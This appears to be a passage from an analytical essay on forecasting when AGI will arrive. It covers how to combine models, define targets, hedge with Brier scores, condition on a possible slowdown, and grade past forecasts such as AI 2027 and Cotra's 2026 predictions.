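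Suppose each method has a typical error (a standard deviation) of two years. Averaging three methods reduces the typical error to 1.2 years if their errors are independent, but only to 1.8 years if the errors have a correlation of 0.7. Yet the correlated methods would agree more closely, with two of them typically differing by about a year and a half, compared with nearly three years for independent methods. Close agreement therefore shows mainly that the errors the methods don't share are small.

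The same caution applies to the list of methods that Lifland and colleagues published in November. Most of them put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but several start from METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic or from Anthropic's own figures. If that evidence is misleading, those methods will all be wrong together. A better test would be to give each method to a different team and have the teams fix their thresholds before seeing one another's dates.

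### How much the definition changes the date

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast for this reached 50% only in 2116.

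The combined forecasts put the automation of every occupation 69 years after machines can do every task, and surveys in 2016 and 2022 found gaps of more than 60 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be the same or very close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ so much. Just before asking about the automation of all occupations, they had asked about specific ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. When asking about tasks, but not occupations, they also told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

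The form of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues got a 50% point 17 years away when they asked in which year machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, and 34 years away when they asked for the chance by particular years. The 69 years between 2047 and 2116 mostly show how unsettled the researchers' views were, so a forecaster can't treat them as an estimate of how long society will take to get from one milestone to the other. Quoting only one of the two dates hides how unsettled those views were.

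The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel used a more precise but demanding definition. An AI would not count if it outperformed 90th-percentile professionals in only 95% of mainly non-physical occupations, cost ten times as much as a person, or was used only inside a company. These conditions probably explain part of the gap between the panel's median of 2050 and forecasts of AGI within a few years. The median superforecaster, given the same question, said 2047. The definition is not entirely consistent, since a footnote to the institute's article describes an AI that beats "top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile.

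Both dates also depend on how the panel will vote, as its 2030 forecasts did. The institute has since reworded its report on those forecasts in response to criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

The same panel also forecast METR's time horizon. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, 20 years before the panel's date for AGI. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would double 34 times in those 20 years and exceed 80 million working years. The experts must therefore expect the trend to slow greatly, or think that even enormous time horizons on software tasks would fall short of the panel's definition of AGI. Either way, their AGI date depends little on the recent trend.

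### How to state the target

A forecast's target should say which work the AI must do, which people it must match, and how often it must succeed. It should also say how much help and background information the AI gets, what it may cost, and whether a private system inside a company counts. Someone other than the forecaster should be able to judge the result. For example:

"By the end of 2032, a company will sell an AI system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each of 50 listed occupations as well as a median professional. The system will get the information and feedback a new employee would get, and using it will cost no more than hiring the professional. Independent reviewers in each occupation will compare the work without knowing whether the AI or the professional did it."

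This target is easier to reach than the panel's because it requires median performance in 50 occupations instead of 90th-percentile performance in all of them. A forecaster who prefers the panel's target should give it a separate, later distribution, because averaging the dates for the two targets would not produce a valid forecast for either.

The forecast also needs to state its assumptions, such as whether governments might slow AI down. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for this. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its forecasters assumed they did not. The group now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who wants the probability that AGI will arrive by a given year has to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

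Redwood Research wanted Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" to include intermediate predictions. These are useful for any distant target because people can check them years earlier. For AGI, some of them should cover work that programs can't score, such as running a project with several colleagues for three months. Otherwise every intermediate prediction could come true while AI remained far from AGI.

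It also helps to give separate ranges for when the measure will reach its threshold and for how long AGI will take after that. Suppose the date when models can do month-long tasks has a standard deviation of one year, and the wait from there to AGI has a standard deviation of four years (both numbers are invented). If the errors are independent, the AGI date has a standard deviation of √(1² + 4²), or 4.1 years. Halving the first standard deviation would reduce the combined one by only about a month.

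## Combining models and allowing for what they omit

A forecaster who has tried several curves, measures and assumptions about compute ends up with several distributions for the same milestone. To get a single forecast, the forecaster has to combine them and then allow for whatever they all leave out.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

A mixture forecast averages the models' probabilities. If F₁(x) is the chance of AGI by date x in the first model, and w₁ is the weight the forecaster gives that model, the mixture is

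F(x) = w₁ × F₁(x) + w₂ × F₂(x) + …

with weights that add up to one. The alternative is to average dates. The forecaster averages the models' 10th percentiles, then their medians, and so on for every other percentile. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, a guide to combining epidemic forecasts, calls the two methods probability averaging and quantile averaging.

Suppose one model is centred on the start of 2032 and another on the start of 2038. Both are normal distributions with a standard deviation of two years, and the forecaster weights them equally.

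| | Middle 80% of the distribution | Chance of AGI before 2032 | Chance of AGI in 2034 or 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | June 2029 – July 2034 | 50% | 14% |
| Second model | June 2035 – July 2040 | 0.1% | 14% |
| Mixture | April 2030 – September 2039 | 25% | 14% |
| Averaged dates | June 2032 – July 2037 | 7% | 38% |

The mixture's variance is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their central dates. Here these are 4 and 9, so the mixture's standard deviation is √13, or about 3.6 years. If the forecaster averages the models' dates instead, the standard deviation stays at two years however far apart the models are.

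Averaging dates puts a 38% probability on two years to which each model gives only 14%. This makes sense if both models are noisy estimates of the same date and the truth probably lies between them, but not if one model is roughly right and the forecaster can't tell which. Disagreements about AGI are often of the second kind, because each doubling of the time horizon either gets easier or doesn't. A mixture is therefore usually safer. It can also include a model in which AGI probably never arrives, which has no median date to average. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* notes that both methods yield a valid probability distribution, so a forecaster who picks the wrong one won't notice from the result.

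Epidemic forecasters sometimes trim a mixture to make it narrower. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, included a version that discards the highest and lowest probabilities at each value. With only three AGI models, this would leave only the middle probability at each value. The Hub's teams supplied percentiles from the 1st to the 99th, and the evaluators treated anything outside that range as impossible. AGI forecasters often publish nothing beyond the 90th percentile, so anyone combining their forecasts has to decide how to distribute the last tenth of the probability, including how much to assign to "never".

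### When several models count as one

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast was a weighted mixture of three measures of progress, and each forecaster chose the weights. The measures gave similar dates, so mixing them can't have widened the forecast much.

How reassuring this is depends on what the models have in common. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, observe that combined forecasts are more valuable when the methods are diverse enough that their errors are not highly correlated. If n models have equally large errors, with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging

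n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent models would. With a correlation of 0.7, three models count as 1.25 and ten count as 1.4. No number of models with that correlation can count as more than 1.43. The errors they share also don't show up as disagreement, so a mixture will be too narrow unless each model's own distribution already allows for them.

In November, Lifland and colleagues compared several methods of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher:

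| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

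The mid-2028 and December 2027 dates both rely on staff reports of their own speed. A forecaster can avoid counting such evidence twice by assigning weights to groups of models that share data instead of to single models. Suppose five models that use one company's data each give a 70% chance of some milestone, and a sixth model with different data gives 30%. Weighting all six equally gives 63%. Giving half the weight to the group of five and half to the sixth gives 50%.

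To get the February date in the table, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. They based that figure on their reading of METR's report on Anthropic. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May gave later dates.

Filtering lets a forecaster use new evidence without rebuilding the model. But even the most aggressive version of the model used here had put the chance of November's speed-up below 4%. If the model's structure is wrong, the runs that survive filtering are wrong too. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

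A mixture can allow for this in advance by including a component for "none of these models is right". Suppose this component starts with a weight of 10%, and that the observed speed-up had a 30% chance under it but only a 4% chance under the models. After the speed-up, its weight is

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 45%

The weights and the 30% are invented, but they show how much a single surprise should reduce trust in a set of models. The forecaster also has to use judgement to choose a distribution of dates for the extra component.

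### How forecasters adjust their own models

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead used the AI Futures model and got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. This moved about ten percentage points of probability from before 2030 to after 2035 and left the chance of arrival between the two dates at about 20%.

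He could have reached the same numbers by mixing the model, at 80% weight, with an alternative, at 20% weight, that gives a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. This form makes the adjustment easier to criticise, because others can say whether they would trust the model that much and whether the alternative is plausible.

Several of the omissions Halstead listed pointed to earlier dates. For example, the model didn't use research taste as evidence about when coding would be automated, and preliminary tests suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. He still lowered both probabilities, partly because he thought "unknown unknowns" should make the median later.

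Halstead built his doubts about the model into the simulations of the next stage, from an Automated Coder to AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, so he capped the wait in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with each of the four options equally likely. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for delays that an idealised model might miss. Unlike adding a fixed number of months, this treats the size of each correction as uncertain.

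Eli Lifland has repeatedly set his forecasts later than his models' results. He moved the AI 2027 model's median from December 2028 to 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) records that he moved the successor model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, so the adjustment mostly stretched the late tail. In August 2026 he moved his forecast later again to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of data.

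Kokotajlo used the same model in December 2025 and kept its median, but spread his probability more widely in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of there still being no AGI in 2050. He put more weight on earlier dates because of his intuition and some private information, and more on later dates out of caution.

Adjustments for what a model omits should start from the median date across its simulations, not from a single run with every parameter set to its median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the two dates can differ significantly.

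### Whether unknown factors push dates later

Lifland and Halstead both assume that whatever they have overlooked will probably cause delay. The usual argument is that more steps can fail than can be skipped. If a forecaster lists the steps to a milestone and forgets one, the missing step can only add time.

The revision of AI 2027's model fits this argument. With Lifland's parameters, the new model put a superhuman coder about five years later than the old one. The old model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before that milestone, because it had a bug and didn't properly allow for diminishing returns. Correcting this added about two years. New parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments also moved the date later, each by about a year.

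Other corrections have moved forecasts earlier. Cotra's biological anchors model gave dates that were too late because algorithms improved faster than she had assumed, and the speed-up that METR reported in November 2026 was a surprise in the same direction. An unforeseen breakthrough or a cheaper method can make a step unnecessary.

When AI helps with AI research, the feedback can also turn a small omission into a large error. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research, but more moderately towards progress then accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A model that omits or understates this feedback will give dates that are too late.

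The direction of the error seems to depend on how the forecaster built the model. A model that lists the steps to AGI tends to miss some. A trend extrapolation already includes ordinary failures, because failed training runs, late chips and abandoned ideas affected past doubling times. Adding a delay for them would count them twice. The trend leaves out changes in conditions, such as automated research or an end to the growth in investment. As of late 2026, AI is already speeding up research, while many forecasters expect limits on investment to take hold only around 2030. Unknown factors may therefore bring near dates forward and push distant ones back, a reason to widen the distribution without shifting it.

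The difference matters most for early dates. Suppose a model gives a median wait of four years, and the logarithm of the wait is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. One forecaster widens this distribution with an independent error as large as the model's own, equally likely to shorten or lengthen the wait. Another makes every wait 25% longer.

| | Chance within 2 years | Median wait | Chance within 10 years |
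|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 8% | 4 years | 97% |
| Widened | 16% | 4 years | 90% |
| Shifted later | 3% | 5 years | 92% |

Widening and shifting have nearly the same effect on the chance of AGI within ten years, but widening doubles the chance within two years, while shifting more than halves it. So a forecaster who says only that "the model is overconfident" leaves unclear whether AGI in the next two years is more or less likely than the model implies.

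Widening the distribution also raises the average wait from 4.5 to 5.1 years without moving the median, because a wait has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero. Unknown factors can therefore raise the average wait even when they are as likely to shorten it as to lengthen it.

### When a hedge improves the score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Take Halstead's second cut, treating "nearly 90%" as exactly 90%:

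| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The cut costs 0.03 if the event happens and saves 0.17 if it doesn't. If such events happen with frequency q, the expected saving is

0.17 × (1 − q) − 0.03 × q = 0.17 − 0.2q

which is positive only if q is below 85%. The break-even point is always halfway between the two forecasts, so Halstead's other cut, from 70% to 60%, pays if such events happen less than 65% of the time.

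A little doubt about the model justifies the first of these cuts. Suppose the probability is 90% if the model is sound and 50% if it is badly wrong. The overall probability falls below 85% once the chance that the model is badly wrong exceeds one in eight. But a forecaster who then went from 80% to 50%, just to be safe, would improve the expected score only if such events happened less than 65% of the time.

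One outcome can't show whether Halstead was right to cut the model's 90% to 80%. If the Automated Coder arrives before 2035, his forecast will score worse than the model's, even if 80% was the better forecast. Distinguishing a true frequency of 80% from one of 90% with reasonable confidence would take about 50 independent forecasts of this kind.

### Making a conditional forecast unconditional

The AI Futures forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The basic formula for including a deliberate slowdown is

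chance of AGI = chance of no slowdown × chance of AGI without one + chance of a slowdown × chance of AGI with one

Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. If that figure assumes no deliberate slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would reduce it to 20%, the unconditional probability would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%.

This is probably too high, because governments and companies are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing quickly. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that without a slowdown, the chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 is 90% if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow. These average to Halstead's 60%. If the chance of a slowdown is 50% when progress is fast and 10% when it is slow, the overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but progress is slow in most of the cases without one. The chance of an Automated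 Coder in the cases without a slowdown is then only 51%, and the unconditional probability falls to 42%.

The 60% is an estimate of what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, but the formula requires an estimate of what will happen in the cases where nobody actually does. Forecasters also have to say when a slowdown would begin, since one that starts in 2029 can't prevent an Automated Coder in 2028.

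Including politics may make the forecast less reliable. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that AI forecasters have a much better record on capabilities than on politics, and that questions such as whether the United States and China will negotiate can't be answered by extending a graph. A forecast can also affect the condition it depends on. Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and called for an industry-wide pause in the same article.

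Separate conditional forecasts are more useful to many readers than one unconditional number. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because decision-makers can't see from a single probability what effect their own choices would have. A forecaster can still publish the unconditional number, as long as they give the chance of a slowdown beside it.

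### How much weight to give experts who disagree

Better information doesn't always lead experts to agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI. After METR's report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while all the AI Futures forecasters considered it likely. He noted that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the forecast dates.

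That disagreement is small enough that the weights hardly matter. But if one group gives 60% and another gives 10%, moving ten percentage points of weight from one to the other changes the combined forecast by five points.

*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites evidence that a group's combined forecast is usually more accurate than a randomly chosen member's. But equal weights give uninformed forecasters as much influence as careful ones. The survey also cites research that reduced errors by averaging only the forecasts of those with the best records.

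Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, so the weight given to each group of forecasters has to depend on its accuracy on nearer-term questions. According to Todd, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did over the 18 months to October 2026, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a modest reason to give experts more weight than superforecasters on AI capabilities. It is only modest because anyone who always expects fast progress will look accurate when progress happens to be fast.

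Experts also defer to one another. Kokotajlo chose a five-month doubling time for coding uplift partly out of respect for Lifland's and Ryan Greenblatt's opinions, so averaging his forecast with theirs counts some of their views twice. A commenter on the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *broad timelines* tries to prevent such double counting by stating probabilities close to those he would hold without deferring. When he does defer, his distribution becomes a bit wider, with a later median but a higher probability of very early dates.

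Forecasters can reasonably start by giving equal weight to each group that reasons independently, and perhaps twice as much to a group with a clearly better record. If three groups give 60%, 40% and 10%, equal weights produce 37%, and doubling the first group's weight produces 43%. A forecaster who settles on 60% has given the other two groups no weight, which would require much stronger evidence than anyone's record now provides.

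### When a hedge is too wide

A wide range can still contain information. A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195, 168 years apart. But according to another passage quoted there, Kokotajlo's distribution for transformative AI gave 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next and 13% to the one after. Those probabilities would be badly wrong if transformative AI were certain to take 50 years.

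Widening a forecast too far, however, discards what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. If a type of event happens 80% of the time, saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.16 and saying 60% gives 0.20, so the more cautious forecast loses nearly half the advantage over always saying 50%. A hedge is too wide when the forecaster would give the same probabilities without having looked at the evidence, or when no result over the next few years would change them.

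How the forecaster reports the range also matters. One reader, who answers "between 2030 and 2040", told Ord that most people seem to find this "pathetically vague". Another suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American universities do for the test scores of the students they admit. For AGI, these also depend less on guesses about the distant future than the 90th percentile does. Lifland's 2025 adjustment moved his 90th percentile by 23 years, partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, so his median and the probability he gives to the next few years are more informative.

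## How such forecasts have turned out and when to revise them

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but we can now check some short-range forecasts of AI progress. These have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

### Forecasts of time horizons

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

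The expert forecast almost exactly matches the old trend. If 1.5 hours doubles every seven months, it reaches 3.4 hours at the end of December. At the four-month pace seen since 2024, it reaches 6.4 hours. Whether or not the panelists did this calculation, their median forecasts did not reflect the speed-up.

Later figures are harder to compare. As of August, METR had added no models to its chart since 8 May, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Faisal reported that the best models in November, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a 50% horizon of about a working week. The 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and at most a fifth for Mythos Preview. If those ratios held for the best models in November, their 80% horizon would be roughly four to eight hours, so the experts' median was probably too low.

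Half of all outcomes should fall above a good median, so one high result doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated. Its answer to the next question is harder to defend. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours at 80% success in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours, the experts' median for 2026, to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so their two medians imply a doubling time of about seven months in 2026 and at least two and a half years after that. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but it seems more likely that many didn't check their two answers against each other.

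Cotra's forecast of the 50% horizon also started from the old trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. After Opus 4.6 came out at about 12 hours, Cotra guessed in March that the year would end above 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. November's figure of roughly 40 hours is at the upper edge of her January range of 15 to 40. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will end the year at about 50 hours, which is twice her January median and half her March guess. The January forecast was too low, but the correction may turn out to be just as far off in the other direction. (METR changed its tasks in between, so neither comparison is exact.)

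### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

In January Cotra also picked two tasks from each of five kinds of work. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She scored these forecasts in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Kind of work | 80% task | By 13 August | 20% task | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
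| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
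| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

The outcome of the forecast about the paper is arguable because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told Cotra that it could not yet explain its results well enough to write them up. She thought AI had beaten this forecast "in spirit". Two AI models helped with the scoring and gave different answers about the birthday party. One answered that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Cotra agreed with the other answer.

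She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her conclusion rests more on how far AI had got within each field than on the number of tasks completed. AI was well ahead in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics and video. The number of tasks completed doesn't support her conclusion on its own. If her probabilities were right, AI should complete five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, and about three by mid-August if each task's chance was spread evenly over time. She counted two as clearly done, one as probably done and one as arguable.

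### The 2022 tournament

Older forecasts mostly erred by expecting too little progress. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated their forecasts for four months. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The tournament's organisers put some of the superforecasters' forecasts about compute into Cotra's biological anchors model and kept her estimate of the compute that transformative AI requires. This gave about a 20% chance that someone could afford the compute by 2050, compared with 46% in Cotra's own version. Since effective compute has grown much faster than even Cotra assumed, the superforecasters' inputs were probably further off than hers.

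Another question asked when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts, with 90% intervals of 2035 to 2120 and 2029 to 2097. The programming condition is very unlikely to be an obstacle for AI that completes week-long software tasks, but one system must meet all four conditions to resolve the question. If that happens before 2035, the date will fall outside the superforecasters' interval.

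During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to this question narrowed by 38%, while the spread among AI experts widened by 35%. Superforecasters can agree on a wrong answer, so the narrowing doesn't show that they became more accurate. Their answers in a survey after the tournament were also inconsistent. Their median chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

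### How AI 2027 has fared

Forecasters who expected fast progress have made errors too. AI 2027, published in April 2025, contained enough numbers for its authors to compare it with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated a "pace of progress" for each measure. If a gain takes six months in the scenario and nine months in reality, the pace is 67%.

They then averaged these figures over categories of prediction, which gave 58–66%. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this method a worse guide. Their headline figure in February was 65%. By July more data had raised it to about 75%, and in August the group put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the average. Some of the August rise may have come from leaving out old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in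 late 2025.

The benchmark predictions were among the early misses. When AI 2027 appeared, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, was about 64%, and the scenario put it at 85% by the end of August 2025. tdko (2025), in *tdko's shortform*, pointed out that it had reached only 75%, about half of the expected gain. One of the scenario's curves for the 80% time horizon was further off. It reached four hours at the end of 2025, but the measured horizon was 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August and 42 minutes for Opus 4.5 near the end of the year. METR's highest figure was still below four hours in May 2026.

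Of the measures of AI's practical effect, coding uplift was furthest below the scenario's prediction. It was at only 17% of the predicted level in the February grading, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the starting uplift. Revenue was at 80% of its predicted level and later overtook the prediction. The largest error in August was about public opinion, as a survey showed no rise in the importance people gave to AI. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

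Other people have graded the same scenario very differently. In early October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* put progress only about a month behind it. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had forecast for five months later. Later that month, Naam found that the task lengths in AI 2027, at 80% success, were 111 times those OpenAI measured on its own internal work. That gap is 6.8 doublings, or more than two years if task lengths double every four months. Most of the disagreement is about which measure to use. The scenario's curve was for coding tasks like METR's, so some of Naam's gap existed from the start. A forecaster who grades a scenario only on test scores will learn little about whether AI is changing real work as quickly as the scenario forecast.

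### How two forecasters changed their minds

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2026 it moved both dates about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | |
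| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: early dates from AI 2027's model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence of AI slowing programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than AI 2027. Lifland: early results from a new model |
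| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and the success of coding agents |

In April both forecasters cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. They also noted that Claude Code's annualized revenue had reached $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Their forecast dates barely changed in August. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group moved its dates much earlier.

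Some of these revisions came from new time horizons, which are evidence about AI, and others from corrections to a model, which are evidence only about the model. Some older changes also reflect a change in the event being forecast. For example, Kokotajlo's November 2020 median of 2030 was for a "point of no return", not for AGI.

### What revisions reveal about calibration

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2032 and expects news that will move this to either 60% or 20%. If the two are equally likely, the average is 40% and the forecast is consistent. If the move to 60% has a 70% chance, the average is 48%, and the forecaster should say 48% now.

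This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to the median date. With a constant 8% yearly chance of AGI, the median is always 8.3 years away, so it moves a year later for every year that passes without AGI, even if the forecaster has made no mistake. The chance of AGI within four years starts at 28%, and after one year without AGI the chance for the remaining three is 22%. This possible fall is balanced by the 8% chance that AGI arrives in the first year, which would raise the probability to 100%. Some of the delay in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates during 2025 was therefore expected, but Kokotajlo's median moved by more than three years in one year.

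A long run of changes in the same direction is more suspicious. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each move were equally likely to be earlier or later, all five would go the same way only one time in 16. He has said that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who work on AI were biased towards them, and that he and other forecasters "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. He seems to have kept adjusting by too little. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between surveys only a year apart.

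Reversals, such as those of 2025 and 2026, are weaker evidence of a problem. A calibrated forecaster who starts at probability p will, on average, make changes whose squares add up to

p × (1 − p)

by the time the outcome is known. The changes are unpredictable, so they don't systematically reinforce or cancel each other, and their squares add up on average to the expected squared distance from p to the final answer of 0 or 1. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the total is 0.25. A change of ten percentage points contributes 0.01, which leaves room for 25 such changes. Someone who goes from 50% to 35%, back to 50% and then up to 65% has used 0.07. Swinging by 30 points every quarter would use 0.36 in a year, and a forecaster who does that is probably overreacting.

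Looking at more forecasters also adds little evidence, because they tend to revise together. In 2025, the Metaculus community and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also moved their forecasts to later dates, and well-known forecasters who revised between January and April 2026 generally moved theirs to earlier ones. They were responding to the same models and to each other, so their shared reversal is little more evidence than one person's would be.

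### What the short-range record can show about AGI

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A good record of forecasting time horizons can only partly make up for it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 20%, but both expected a time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026. The measured horizon matched what both expected, so it is no reason to prefer either forecaster. They disagree about how far a 40-hour horizon is from AGI, which the measurement didn't test.

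Cotra similarly does not think that the early arrival of nearer milestones should automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme ones. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and AI tends to do better on those.

Short-range forecasts are more useful for checking whether someone's ranges are too narrow. If a forecaster's 60% intervals are well calibrated, there is only about a 5% chance that three or fewer of ten independent outcomes will fall inside them. Ten forecasts of horizons, revenue, uplift and chip supply could therefore expose serious overconfidence within a year or two. Someone who is overconfident about next year's revenue is probably overconfident about AGI too, though nobody has been able to test how well overconfidence at one year predicts overconfidence at ten. Hadshar makes the same point about superforecasters, whose record comes mainly from short-range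 questions about politics and economics.

### Recording the forecast and its expected readings

To learn from new results, a forecaster has to write down beforehand what the forecast implied. The record should include the milestone, the full distribution, the assumptions, the weight on each model and which statistic each date represents. After AI 2027 was published, several newspapers reported a delay by comparing its most likely year with a median or with a result from a later model, and in some cases attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo.

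The record should also include the readings each model predicts. For illustration, suppose a forecaster starts from a time horizon of 40 hours and gives a 70% weight to horizons continuing to double every 3.6 months and 30% to a return to doubling every seven months. The next table is based on three assumptions: a later measurement lands exactly on the slower trend, METR's factor of two is a 95% range, and ordinary yearly shocks have a volatility of 0.5.

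| Time since the first reading | Expected on the faster trend | Expected on the slower trend | Weight left on the faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 127 hours | 72 hours | 55% |
| One year | 403 hours | 131 hours | 30% |

Even a disappointing result after six months should leave this forecaster slightly in favour of the faster trend. Calculating the new weights in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result or panic over it.

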